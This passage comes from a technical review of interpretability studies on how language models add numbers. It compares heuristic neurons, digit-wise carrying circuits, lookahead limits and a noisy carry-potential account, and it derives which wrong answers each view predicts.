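| Remainder | A number leaves a given remainder | An operand leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | A number has certain digits in certain places | The sum has a 6 in the tens place |
| Identical operands | The two operands are equal | In subtraction, promotes 0 |
| Multiple results | The answer belongs to a small set | In division, the answer is 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

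The range example is neuron 9208 in the model's last layer. It is active for 188+67 because the sum, 255, lies in its interval. The ten numbers that its output promotes most strongly are 250 to 259, so it promotes the correct answer but also nine wrong ones, which other neurons, such as those for sums that end in 5, would have to rule out.

Neuron 9208 is a direct heuristic, because it promotes possible answers. The neuron that detects a remainder of 2 in an operand is an indirect heuristic. Its strongest outputs include 542, 792 and 979, which are not plausible answers to any particular sum, so it probably passes information to later neurons.

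A program assigned the labels. To test a neuron for the interval from 240 to 270, for example, it listed every pair of operands whose sum falls in that interval, which is nearly 8,000 of about 90,600 pairs. It then listed the same number of pairs, choosing those to which the neuron contributed most, and counted how many pairs were on both lists. If the overlap was 60 per cent or more, it gave the neuron the label. By this test, 91 per cent of the important neurons implement at least one heuristic.

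An unselective neuron would overlap with that interval by about 9 per cent, so 60 per cent is far above chance. But the program tests every neuron against many intervals, remainders and patterns, and the broad ones are easier to match. For example, an operand of 100 or less covers a third of all pairs. The researchers had no correct labels to check against, so they set the threshold by estimating the number of false matches by hand. They acknowledge that they defined the types themselves and that a model's own categories may differ.

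### Removing the heuristics

A label only describes when a neuron is active. To test whether the model needs the neurons of a given heuristic, Nikankin and colleagues set them all to zero and tested two groups of 100 prompts that the model had answered correctly, one where the heuristic applied and one where it did not. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, on the prompts where the heuristic applied, and usually fell less on the others. It did not fall to zero partly because some neurons stay inactive on prompts that fit their rule, and partly because other heuristics still support the right answer.

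In a second test, they worked out which heuristics should apply to a prompt and removed the neurons that matched those heuristics best. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons belonging to heuristics that didn't apply. Both groups come from the arithmetic circuit and differ only in whether their rules fit the sum, so the comparison shows that the labels identify the neurons a particular answer depends on.

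The researchers also asked whether the heuristics replace an earlier method during training. They analysed published copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training, from step 23,000, the earliest copy with good arithmetic, to step 143,000. The final heuristics appear gradually. At each point, the neurons that keep their role to the end account for 79 per cent, on average, of what all the heuristics contribute. Removing 25 applicable neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so the researchers found no sign of another mechanism. However, Pythia gets only 30 per cent of these additions right at the end of training, and a model that learns to add well may develop differently.

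### What differs when the model is wrong

Nikankin and colleagues considered two ways a bag of heuristics could fail. Too few heuristics might apply to a problem, or the ones that apply might work badly. For instance, a neuron that normally activates when the first operand is even might stay inactive on 226−68, or its output might do little to promote the right answer. They compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong.

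On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the failed prompts than to the successful ones, so the wrong answers did not come from a shortage of heuristics. The researchers multiplied each neuron's activity by how strongly its output promotes the right answer, and added up the results. The total was slightly lower on the failed prompts. They concluded that the model fails mainly because its heuristics support the right answer too weakly.

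The first finding is more informative than the second because it rules out a natural guess. The second is close to a restatement of the failure, since these neurons supply most of the right answer's score, and one would expect that score to be low when the model gives a wrong answer. The difference was also small, and the total leaves out how strongly the neurons supported the answer the model gave, so it can't explain why a model would write 245 rather than 254 for 188+67.

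Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as ordinary sums, word problems and Python code, and found a core set of neurons used for all three forms. When a model solved a problem in one form but not in another, they copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction.

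On their reading, a failing model has the right circuit in the wrong state. That fits the finding that failed prompts don't lack heuristics. But the copied activity came from neurons that write the answer, in a successful run that had already reached it, so copying may have supplied the answer without repairing the calculation. The original fault could lie earlier, for example in how the model processed the word problem.

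### Swapped operands and unfamiliar symbols

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, argue from behaviour alone that models match patterns and have not learned the rule for addition. They reason that a model that had learned the rule should give the same answer to A+B and B+A, and should still add correctly when other symbols replace the digits. They test models from 2024 and early 2025, including closed ones such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on operands of up to 20 digits. The prompts tell the model to think step by step, so these are not the single-pass answers that Nikankin and colleagues studied.

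For the test of order, Yan and colleagues gave seven open models 50,000 pairs of swapped sums, with ten attempts at each. These are the results for four of the models at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that leaves some randomness in the choice of tokens:

| Model | Overall accuracy | One order right and the other wrong in at least five attempts | The same in all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 43.3% | 3,232 | 6 |
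| Llama3.3-70B | 79.6% | 5,086 | 1,771 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0% | 3,961 | 151 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.1% | 812 | 25 |

The highest counts came at temperature 0, with 13,324 pairs for Llama3.1-8B and 7,442 for Qwen2.5-7B, again with a threshold of five attempts. A model that made mistakes at random would produce similar counts. If Qwen2.5-7B is right 83 per cent of the time and order makes no difference, it should get A+B right and B+A wrong in 0.83 × 0.17 × 50,000 pairs, or about 7,060. For Llama3.1-8B the same calculation gives about 12,280. If the published counts include failures in either direction, these estimates double. The calculation is rough, because mistakes are more common on long sums, but it shows that most of these inconsistencies could come from random mistakes.

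For 1,771 pairs of numbers, Llama3.3-70B got the sum right in one order and wrong in the other in all ten attempts. Random slips can't explain this dependence on order. Heuristics might, because a rule may apply to the first operand without a matching rule for the second. But a model that wrote out column addition could show the same pattern if it copied one of the two numbers less reliably.

In the other test, Yan and colleagues replaced the digits with letters, so that u stood for 0, d for 1 and a for 2. The prompt listed the sum of every pair of letters, explained how to carry, and worked through two examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.8 to 7.5 per cent, GPT-4o's from 93.4 to 9.6, and DeepSeek-V3's from 98.9 to 16.1. The accuracy of a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell less, from 99.2 to 56.0.

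An answer counts as wrong in these figures if any letter is wrong, which lowers scores on long sums. A model that got each column right 90 per cent of the time would get only 12 per cent of 20-column sums right. In a supplementary experiment, Qwen2.5-7B could sometimes follow the table. It solved 55 per cent of the letter sums with one to three digits and 0.4 per cent of those with 18 to 20.

Training on one notation did not help with the other. After training on ordinary sums in digits, Qwen2.5-7B scored 97 per cent on digits and zero on letters. After training on letter sums, it scored 31 per cent on letters and zero on digits, but it may have scored zero because it was replying in letters.

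The collapse is good evidence that these models' skill is tied to digits. It is what we would expect from the heuristics in Llama3-8B, which respond to particular numbers, but it also fits the other accounts, since there is no reason for a helix built from numbers or a carrying circuit trained on digit tokens to work on letters. The letter test is therefore evidence against an abstract rule that a model could apply to any symbols, but it does little to distinguish between the mechanisms that researchers have proposed. Yan and colleagues say that the underlying circuits remain unidentified.

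### Whether enough heuristics make an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues place the bag of heuristics between a robust algorithm and memorisation, but the line between heuristics and an algorithm is not clear. For 188+67, a rule that the answer lies from 240 to 270 leaves 31 possibilities. A rule that it ends in 5 reduces them to 245, 255 and 265, and a rule that its tens digit is 5 leaves only 255. If such rules covered every sum up to 600 and never misfired, the model would make no mistakes in this range. One could fairly call that procedure an algorithm for finding the one number that satisfies every condition.

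The two methods differ more clearly in the size of the numbers they can handle. Column addition uses the same table and carrying rule in every column, so a pupil who can add three-digit numbers can add thirty-digit ones. A neuron for sums between 240 and 270 doesn't help with sums in the millions, so a model would need more neurons or another method for those. Nikankin and colleagues could not test this because they restricted their study to one-token answers. They also warn that models that read numbers digit by digit might work differently. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) is relevant to both points because it studies Gemma-2-2b, which reads single digits, on operands of up to nine digits. The researchers expected a model that adds well to have learned general rules, but they report that this one had not.

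Calling a neuron a "heuristic" also leaves part of the computation unexplained. A neuron that is active when the sum lies between 240 and 270 must receive information that already depends on both operands. The label describes what the neuron detects but not how the network combined the operands, and that step could be quite systematic.

### One mechanism or two

Anthropic's researchers say that several of the features they found in Claude 3.5 Haiku take the form of these heuristics. Features for an operand's size or last digit correspond to indirect heuristics, and features for properties of the sum correspond to direct ones. Heuristics about ranges could make up the magnitude pathway, and those about final digits the last-digit pathway. Some neurons fit neither pathway, such as the one for sums with a 6 in the tens place.

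The accounts differ more over how the parts are organised. Nikankin and colleagues describe the heuristics as unrelated. However, Anthropic's interventions on Haiku weakened one pathway as a whole and left the other mostly intact, which should not happen if the rules are unrelated. The knock-outs in Llama3-8B could not have revealed such pathways, because the researchers measured only the effect on the final answer. So the two sets of results are compatible, and the heuristics may be more organised than the word "bag" suggests.

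GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B allow a more direct comparison, since Kantamneni and Tegmark studied them too and concluded that they use a single method, the Clock algorithm. At some layers, their nine-term helix for the sum fits the activity at the last token better than a general-purpose statistical summary with 27 dimensions. The two views can both be true of the same neuron. One that is active when the sum is a multiple of 5 implements a remainder rule in the heuristics view and marks the peak of a wave with period 5 in the Clock view. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features, which earlier work had reported, as only part of the mechanism. The remaining dispute is whether the rules depend on a common representation of the sum. If they do, disturbing that representation should disrupt many of them together.

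In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) group the neurons in a third way, by the column of digits that their activity depends on. They found largely separate groups for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as one token. They then copied one group's activity from one sum into another. For example, copying the units group's activity from 261+512 into 347+231 changes the answer from 578 to 573, because the first sum's answer, 773, ends in 3. In Llama3-8B, this produced exactly the intended answer in 51 per cent of cases for units, 33 per cent for tens and 68.5 per cent for hundreds.

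Baeumel and colleagues take this as evidence that models do more than apply heuristics. But a digit-pattern neuron could belong to one of their groups, so the two findings are compatible. The groups are also very large. In Llama3-8B, an average of 60 per cent of a layer's neurons belong to at least one group, compared with the 1.5 per cent that Nikankin and colleagues found sufficient. The transfers also used only sums in which no column produces a carry. Each digit of the answer then depends only on its own column, so a model can compute the digits separately and still be right. When a column does produce a carry, the computation of the next digit has to take it into account.

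## The view that models learn to carry

Researchers who think that models carry disagree about how well they do it. Small networks trained only on addition can learn an exact procedure. Pretrained language models seem to use a rougher one. They may work out the carry from only the next column to the right, or estimate it as a continuous quantity and round it down.

### An exact procedure in small networks

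*Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) analyses a one-layer transformer with three attention heads. The model learned to add five-digit numbers from about 1.8 million examples, out of 10 billion possible sums, so it can't simply have memorised the answers. Like a language model, it writes the answer from left to right, always using six digits, with leading zeros if necessary.

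Their analysis starts from three things that any correct addition procedure must compute for a pair of digits. The first is the last digit of the pair's sum before any incoming carry is added, which they call Base Add. The second is whether the pair produces a carry by itself (Make Carry 1). The third is whether the pair adds up to 9 (Make Sum 9), because such a column passes on any carry that reaches it.

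Each of the three heads handles a different column. When the model is about to write a digit in the middle of the answer, one head does Base Add on that digit's own column. Another detects whether the next column to the right produces a carry, adds up to 9 or does neither. The third detects only whether the column after that produces a carry. The MLP then combines the results. There are only 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, so the MLP could store the right digit for each one, although Quirke and Barez did not test this step.

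The researchers tested each head by replacing its output with its average output. On sums without carries, this raised the model's loss (a measure of how wrong its predictions are) from 0.05 to 3.7 for the Base Add head, but only to 0.08 for either of the others.

A model built like this can follow a carry through only one column that adds up to 9, so it gets 45+55 right but should fail on 445+555, which has two such columns. Quirke and Barez predicted this failure from their analysis and then confirmed it by experiment. Few studies of addition have used a mechanism to predict an error that nobody had yet looked for.

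The model's exact wrong answer is less certain. For 555+446, which equals 1001, their pseudocode gives 0001, because it loses only the carry into the thousands. A follow-up by Quirke, Neo and Barez, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, gives the same model's answer as 0901. It describes the model more simply, as checking only whether the neighbouring column produces a carry by itself, whereas the pseudocode looks one column further.

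The follow-up set out to remove the failure. Neither extra heads nor more practice on long chains of carries was enough for a one-layer model, but a second layer was. From the models that succeeded, Quirke, Neo and Barez worked out a procedure that runs from left to right and is always correct. It gives each pair of digits one of three values:

0 if the digits add up to 8 or less (no carry)  
1 if they add up to 10 or more (a carry)  
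U if they add up to 9 (uncertain)

The units column is never uncertain, because nothing can arrive from its right, so a 9 there counts as 0. A second rule combines the value X of one column with the value Y of the column to its right:

TriAdd(X, Y) = Y if X is U, and X otherwise

For 147+255, the tens column has the value U and the units column has the value 1. TriAdd(U, 1) is 1, so a carry reaches the hundreds, and the first digit of the answer is 1+2+1 = 4. For 555+446, the hundreds and tens columns are both U, and the units column again determines whether they carry. However many columns in a row add up to 9, the chain ends at the units column at the latest, so the model can always write the first digit correctly.

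The researchers trained 46 networks with up to 15 digits per operand and tested each on a million problems, and 29 of them made fewer than ten mistakes. A one-layer network for five-digit sums made 12,621 mistakes, while two-layer networks of the same kind made none. Long chains of carries are very rare in random sums, so the researchers built 60 per cent of the training examples around hard cases such as these. The ordinary text that language models learn from is not weighted toward hard cases in this way.

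An automated search found the same subtasks, in the order that the procedure requires, in all 27 accurate networks that could add. The researchers had derived the procedure from these networks, so the interventions are better evidence. In one five-digit network, they kept 48 of 152 components and held the rest at their average activity. The network retained 94 per cent of its accuracy, but it retained none when they kept a random set of 48 components instead. When they swapped in activity that differed only in the deciding carry, the digit that depended on this carry changed. Control swaps did not have this effect.

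The most detailed of these tests covered only four networks and did not show which head, if any, picks out the column that decides the carry. The networks are also tiny, with about 10 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Quirke, Neo and Barez do not claim that large language models add this way. They cite Anthropic's account of Claude 3.5 Haiku as evidence that such models use different, hybrid circuits.

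### Sums longer than those in training

In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), Jelassi, Wu and colleagues trained networks to add numbers of up to five digits and tested them on numbers of up to 20 digits. These networks produce all the digits of the answer at once, so they do not face the usual problem of having to write the first digit before the last.

Accuracy depended heavily on how a network tracked the positions of digits. Networks that registered the distance between digits got up to 99.9 per cent of 10-digit sums and 98.3 per cent of 15-digit sums right, but at most 21.3 per cent of 20-digit sums. Networks that registered each digit's absolute position got at most 3.1 per cent of six-digit sums right. Carrying does not explain this second result, because such networks also failed on longer numbers in a task without carries, where the correct answer for 99 and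 35 was 24.

The researchers examined the errors of a network of intermediate size, which got 57 per cent of 20-digit sums right. Almost all its failures came on sums with at least three carries, two of them in a row. This would be true even if the failures had nothing to do with carries, because adding random 20-digit numbers nearly always involves that much carrying. About half of the columns produce a carry, so more than 99.9 per cent of such sums have at least three carries, and about 98 per cent have two in a row.

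Jelassi and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of carries, a fairer comparison because it accounts for how common each kind of sum is. Accuracy fell once a sum reached those thresholds, but additional carries made no further difference. If long chains were the main problem, accuracy should have kept falling as they grew longer. The wrong answers usually had only a few wrong digits, and when only one was wrong, it tended to be the first or second. A network that lost carries at random would make mistakes throughout the number, so a digit's position in the answer seems to matter as well as the carrying.

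Later work, including *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024), extended this research to sums with more operands as well as more digits.

### Separate digits in pretrained models

In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) finds that the first layer of a two-layer network mostly adds the digits in each column. Attention in the second layer then determines which columns need a carry, and the final MLP adds it. Kruthoff also reports evidence of the same division of work in three pretrained language models with 7 billion parameters each, but calls this evidence only suggestive.

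In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds by looking for neurons whose activity depends on the pair of digits in one column. For example, the sums 157+431, 237+361 and 767+211 all have 7+1 in the units column, so a neuron that works on the units should respond similarly to all three.

Copying the hundreds group's activity from one sum into another in Llama3-8B raised the probability of the intended answer by 46 percentage points. No other answer that could result from mixing the two sums' digits gained more than about 5 points. The transfers changed the answer as intended about half the time in OLMo 2 7B, but only 15 to 34 per cent of the time in Llama3-70B.

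Carrying needs this kind of separation, because it treats a number as a row of digits, but it also needs a link between neighbouring columns. The main experiments left carries out, but a supplementary experiment on Llama3-8B included them, and the researchers concluded that the model used the same mechanisms.

In Llama3-8B, the 100 most important neurons for addition and the 100 most important for subtraction overlap by only 9 to 20 per cent, depending on the column. By contrast, when Quirke, Neo and Barez trained a small addition network to subtract as well, it reused most of its existing components. Small networks are therefore an uncertain guide to how large ones work.

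### Looking one column ahead

Baeumel and colleagues' *The Lookahead Limitation* examines the link between columns by testing how much of the rest of a three-digit answer a model has computed when it is about to write the hundreds digit. The researchers trained probes to identify the answer's digits from the model's internal activity at this point. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit at a time, the probes identified the hundreds digit well and the tens digit less well, and they got the units digit right less than 24 per cent of the time at every layer. In Llama-3-8B they could identify all three digits, as expected, because that model writes them as a single token.

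The researchers inferred from this that the models ignore the units column when they write the hundreds digit. The inference is weaker than it looks, because all a model needs from the units column is whether it produces a carry. A probe given only that information would predict a units digit of 0 when there was a carry and 9 when there wasn't, and with random digits it would be right 19 per cent of the time. A score below 24 per cent is therefore compatible with a model that represents the carry.

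The researchers turned their idea into an explicit rule. Let t be the raw column sum of the neighbouring column and m the largest carry that could ever reach it (1 for two operands). The rule works out the outgoing carry twice, once assuming that nothing arrives and once assuming that m arrives:

t/10, rounded down  
(t + m)/10, rounded down

If the two results agree, that result is the carry. Otherwise, the carry is one of the two, picked at random. For 147+255, t is 9, so the results are 0 and 1, and the rule's answer wrongly starts with 3 half the time.

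They then built five sets of 100 sums to cover every way in which a carry can affect the hundreds digit:

| Tens digits add up to | Carry from the units | Example | Is one column enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 9 | No | 231+124 = 355 | Yes |
| Less than 9 | Yes | 236+125 = 361 | Yes |
| Exactly 9 | Yes | 246+155 = 401 | No |
| More than 9 | Not specified | 252+163 = 415 | Yes |
| Exactly 9 | No | 256+142 = 398 | No |

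Mistral and Gemma did well on the three sets where one column is enough and had trouble with the first digit on the other two. These results are much better evidence than the probes. The last set is the most informative because 256+142 involves no carry, so sometimes dropping carries wouldn't explain a wrong answer, but failing to predict whether a carry is coming would.

Baeumel and colleagues also predicted how often the rule should get the first digit right. The tens digits can add up to 19 different totals, from 0 to 18, and the rule has to guess for only one of them:

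(18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 19 = 97.4%

Gemma got 97.12 per cent of first digits right without a worked example in the prompt and 98.04 per cent with one. Mistral got 94.60 and 97.46 per cent. The researchers consider this an almost exact match.

However, the calculation treats all 19 totals as equally likely, when 9 is the most common and comes up in about one sum in ten. The rule should therefore be right about 95 per cent of the time. Gemma did better. Even if all the mistakes it made when given a worked example were on sums where the tens digits add up to 9, it must have got about four in five of those sums right. Using only the tens column, it would have got little more than half of them right. So the rule identifies where these models are weak, but Gemma apparently also uses some information from digits further to the right.

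More operands allow larger carries, so a single column is less often enough to determine the carry. With four operands, the carry can be as high as 3, so the rule has to guess whenever the neighbouring column's raw sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. In 186+261+198+256, the tens digits add up to 28, which could lead to a carry of 2 or 3. The units add up to 21, which raises the tens total to 30, so the right carry is 3 and the answer is 901. The researchers' method predicts 87.8 per cent accuracy for the first digit, while weighting the totals by how often they occur gives 85 per cent.

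They tested 5,000 problems for each number of operands from two to eleven, and report that Mistral's and Gemma's accuracy declined as the rule predicts. But the rule's assumption of a random choice is crude. A raw sum of 17 in the tens column becomes 20 only if a carry of 3 arrives from the units, which happens about 2 per cent of the time. A model that looked at only one column but chose the likelier carry would do better than the rule. Measuring how close a column is to sending a larger carry helps to describe such a model.

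### The carry as a continuous quantity

Liuyuan Wen, Xun Zhu and colleagues at Nanjing University propose a measure of this kind in *The Shape of Addition*. For any column, they take the raw column sums to its right, divide the nearest by 10, the next by 100 and so on, and add the results. They call the total the carry potential, written Φ:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the raw sum of the column immediately to the right, r₂ is the raw sum of the next column to the right, and so on. In the paper's example, 123+392+136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the potential at the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Its whole-number part, 1, is the true carry. The potential is the sum of everything to the right of the column, divided by the column's place value. For 147+255, the potential at the hundreds column is (47+55)/100 = 1.02.

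The three-value procedure in the small networks always finds the whole-number part of the potential Φ, however many columns there are. A one-column lookahead uses only the first term of Φ. For 147+255, this term is 0.9, which isn't enough to determine whether the total reaches 1. With two operands, the remaining terms add up to less than 0.2, so they can change the carry only when the first term is 0.9.

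Wen and colleagues suggest that language models use more than the first term but get the total slightly wrong. In their model, the estimated potential is the true potential plus an error ε, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The model rounds its estimate down to get the carry:

Estimated potential = Φ + ε  
Carry used = estimated potential, rounded down

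The carry is wrong if ε pushes the estimate past a whole number. Let δ be the fractional part of Φ, and let Q(z) be the probability that a value from the standard normal distribution exceeds z. Then:

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

The first term is the chance that the estimate falls below the whole number beneath Φ, which makes the model use too small a carry. The second is the chance that it reaches the whole number above Φ, which makes the carry too large.

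If σ is 0.05, the error rate is 34 per cent at a potential of 1.02, about 2 per cent at 1.10, and practically zero at 1.5. A graph of the error rate against Φ therefore rises steeply near the whole numbers and is flat between them, a shape the researchers compare to a bathtub.

The error term, or "noise", stands for whatever makes the model's estimates differ between sums that have the same potential. The model's answers to any one sum did not vary between attempts, because the researchers always took the most probable token.

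The formula can't apply to every column. The units column receives no carry, so its potential is 0 and the formula gives an error rate of 50 per cent, which is absurd. The researchers report that the first and last columns have different error patterns from those in between.

### Errors in Qwen3-4B

To test the formula, the researchers gave Qwen3-4B, an open model that reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit so that one mistake could not cause another.

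One of the published wrong answers comes from a sum with longer numbers, 651507672825 + 369229089834 + 294552136401. The correct total is 1315288899060, but the model wrote 1315289000060. The first wrong digit is the 9 in the millions column, which should be an 8. The last six digits of the operands add up to 899,060, so the potential at that column is about 0.90. The true carry is 0, but the model wrote the digit that a carry of 1 would give.

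Across all the sums, errors were most common where the potential was close to a whole number and rarest about halfway between whole numbers. The best fit to the formula gave a σ of about 0.05 and an R² of 0.80, so the curve accounts for 80 per cent of the variation in the error rate. The fit included only digits that were off by one and left out ranges of Φ with few examples.

The position of the peaks alone does not favour noise over a short lookahead, because both would concentrate errors near whole numbers. With three operands, a one-column lookahead is uncertain only when the potential is within 0.2 of a whole number.

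The researchers assumed that the model adds up each column correctly. To check this, they trained a probe to read the raw column sum from the last layer, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The probe chose the correct sum out of 28 possibilities 89 per cent of the time. They accept that a minority of errors probably come from faulty column sums. Of 705 wrong digits sampled, 93 per cent were off by one.

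Other probes tested what else one could read from the last layer when the model writes the fifth digit of its answer:

| What the probe had to read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The digit the model wrote | 98.81% |
| The last digit of the raw column sum | 98.60% |
| The true incoming carry | 96.84% |
| The correct digit | 94.85% |
| The carry potential, rounded down | 92.08% |
| Whether the model was right | 82.41% |

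The activity thus contains much information about the right answer even when the model writes the wrong one. The potential was harder to read than the carry itself, which is a slight problem for the theory. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of converting a continuous position into a whole number. Alternatively, the model may have already done most of its rounding by the last layer.

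They also made a two-dimensional map of this activity, in which similar states lie close together. The states form ten clusters, one for each digit the model writes, and within each cluster they separate by carry. Cases with the same raw column sum form a path from one digit's cluster to the next as the potential rises. Most of the errors lie between clusters. The researchers found the same ordering when they measured distances in the full 2,560-dimensional space, a useful check because two-dimensional maps of such data can mislead.

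Next, they intervened along one of these threads. They took cases in which the raw column sum ends in 3, so that a carry of 1 gives the digit 4 and a carry of 2 gives 5. They then shifted the model's activity towards the typical state for 5 (a positive shift) or for 4 (a negative one), and recorded how large a shift it took to change the answer:

| Carry potential | Correct digit | Digit the model wrote | Shift needed to change it |
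|---|---|---|---|
| 1.62 | 4 | 4 | +0.5 |
| 1.96 | 4 | 5 | −0.1 |
| 2.00 | 5 | 4 | +0.3 |
| 2.36 | 5 | 5 | −0.5 |

The two cases near 2 needed smaller shifts, as the theory predicts. But there were only four cases, and the intervention was at the last layer, where moving the state towards the typical state for 5 is almost certain to make 5 more likely. A model that was unsure of its answer for any other reason would also need a smaller shift to change from one digit to the other.

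In their last test, they tried to repair mistakes as the model made them. One probe read the raw column sum and another estimated the potential. The program replaced the model's digit if it did not match the raw sum plus any carry compatible with the estimate to within 0.1. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.26 to 89.56 per cent, and the share of fully correct answers from 28.1 to 32.4 per cent. The program corrected about 30 per cent of the wrong digits and introduced errors in just under 2 per cent of the right ones.

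The improvement confirms that information about the right digit survives in the last layer, but it's weak evidence for a continuous potential. A simpler program that replaced the model's digit with one a probe had read directly reached 89.13 per cent. On the larger Qwen3-8B, it did slightly better than the program based on the potential.

In a variation with no tolerance around the estimated potential, the correction gave 86.7 per cent accuracy. Using the true raw column sum instead of the probe's reading raised this to 90.5 per cent, while using the true carry raised it to 96.0 per cent. The carry was therefore the weaker of the two signals, at least as the probes read them.

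The estimated noise grew quickly with the number of operands, from 0.05 for three to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. At 0.25, the formula gives an error rate of almost 5 per cent even halfway between whole numbers, so it predicts some errors in every column. Qwen3-8B on 12-digit numbers and Gemma-3-4B on 10-digit numbers showed the same pattern of peaks, with noise of about 0.05 and 0.07 respectively and an R² of about 0.7.

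Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on maps and probes and did not locate the full circuit that computes the carry. They studied mainly addition, and their method requires models that read one digit at a time. They expect models that read several digits as one token to have a similar structure, but with the carry signals mixed together inside each token. This matters for closed models such as GPT-5, which group digits in threes.

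The researchers also applied their analysis to the small networks that Quirke, Neo and Barez had trained. An addition network that had not finished training made errors in the same bathtub pattern, and its internal states formed continuous bridges between neighbouring digits. In a fully trained network, the states fell into more isolated clusters. This agrees with Quirke, Neo and Barez's finding that the last step in their accurate networks responds to the carry like an on-off switch. Approximate carrying may therefore be a stage on the way to exact carrying, which a network reaches only if it trains on enough hard cases.

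## Which wrong answers each view predicts

Each view of how models add implies that some wrong answers should be more common than others, but few papers work out which ones. Baeumel and colleagues do so for one-column lookahead, and *The Shape of Addition* does so for noisy carrying. No source makes such predictions for separate size and last-digit pathways or for heuristics, so the ones given here are original to this report, as are most of the paired sums below. All the predictions assume that the model answers immediately, without written steps or a calculator, and has lined up the operands' digits correctly.

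### One answer, several faults

If a model answers 85 to 36+59, that error on its own does almost nothing to distinguish the three views, because each can explain it. A model that adds column by column answers 85 if it loses the carry from 6+9. A model with two pathways can produce 85 without any carrying. If its magnitude pathway estimates the total at 89 and its last-digit pathway correctly gives 5, the nearest number to 89 that ends in 5 is 85. A collection of heuristics can also produce 85 if the rules that favour the eighties outweigh those that favour the nineties.

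The answer fits badly with both carrying mechanisms that researchers have proposed for pretrained models. Under one, the model looks one column ahead, which always detects this carry because the units digits add up to 15. Under the other, the carry potential at the tens column is 1.5, as far as possible from a whole number, so noise of 0.05 would almost never cause an error there. The schoolteacher's diagnosis needs a cruder mechanism that loses any carry with equal probability.

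Adding 32+43=75 involves no carry, so the model can't get it wrong by dropping one. A size estimate that is too low by more than 5 still gives 65, and one that is too high by more than 5 gives 85. Carrying could produce 85 only if the model added a carry where 2+3 doesn't create one, and it could not produce 65, because that would take a carry of −1.

A model could also get 65 by taking 3+4 to be 6. But a model that makes mistakes adding columns should also make them in the units column, and so answer 74 or 76 about as often as 65 or 85. A fault in the magnitude pathway alone would leave the last digit correct.

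A fault in the last-digit pathway should produce near misses. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the lookup features for 6 and 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the answer spread over about five numbers. A similar accidental fault would make the model answer 36+59 with a number such as 94 or 97 instead of 95. Lost or invented carries can't explain a wrong last digit, because nothing is carried into the units column.

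### Two ways to join size and last digit

The published account of Haiku doesn't give a rule for what happens when the pathways disagree. Two simple rules would give the right answer most of the time:

- Take the number nearest the estimate that has the right last digit.
- Read the tens digit off the estimate and put the last digit after it.

Let d be the last digit of the true sum and e the error in the estimate. The nearest-number rule fails when e is more than 5 in either direction, whatever the sum. The reading-off rule fails when the estimate falls into a different group of ten:

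Too low by ten: e < −d  
Too high by ten: e ≥ 10 − d

The two rules fail at the same point for sums that end in 5, so 36+59 and 32+43 can't distinguish them, but sums that end in 0 can. For example, 40+50 and 41+49 both equal 90. If the estimate is 89, the nearest-number rule gives 90 for both, while the reading-off rule gives 80. A dropped carry would also explain 80 for 41+49, where 1+9 makes 10, but not for 40+50, which has no carry.

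In this pair, a model may have memorized 40+50 because it is a round sum. The pair 51+42 and 45+48 avoids this problem. Both sums equal 93, and only 45+48 has a carry. But the estimate now has to be at least 4 too low before the reading-off rule fails, so there will be fewer errors to count.

The evidence from Haiku is mixed. Some of its important features represent numbers that start with a 9, which fits reading off. Reading off also fits one of the interventions, in which the model answered 98 after the researchers suppressed the features for an operand ending in 6. If the magnitude pathway put the total at 92, choosing the nearest number ending in 8 would have given 88. However, "near 92" is only a label, and if the estimate was 94 or 95, the nearest such number would also be 98.

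The spread over five numbers favours the nearest-number rule. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that the estimate is equally likely to be off by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. The reading-off rule would then fail on 40 per cent of sums ending in 0 or 9 and 20 per cent of those ending in 1 or 8, which averages 12 per cent over all last digits. Haiku answers every sum up to 99+99 correctly, as the nearest-number rule would with the same estimates. This calculation is only suggestive, because the spread of answers after one intervention isn't the same as the error from one sum to the next. But if Haiku does read off the tens digit, something else must be making the estimate more precise.

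### Two sums with two carries each

Carrying views differ over which carries are hard. The sums 147+255=402 and 147+285=432 have the same units digits, and both have a carry out of the units and another out of the tens. A model that loses carries at random should do equally badly on both. The carry potentials at the hundreds column are different:

147+255: (47 + 55)/100 = 1.02  
147+285: (47 + 85)/100 = 1.32

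With noise of 0.05, the formula in *The Shape of Addition* gives an error rate of 34 per cent for 147+255 (at 1.02) and practically zero for 147+285 (at 1.32). One-column lookahead also predicts more errors on 147+255, because the tens digits add up to 9 and the carry can't be determined from them alone. In 147+285 the tens digits add up to 12, so the carry is certain.

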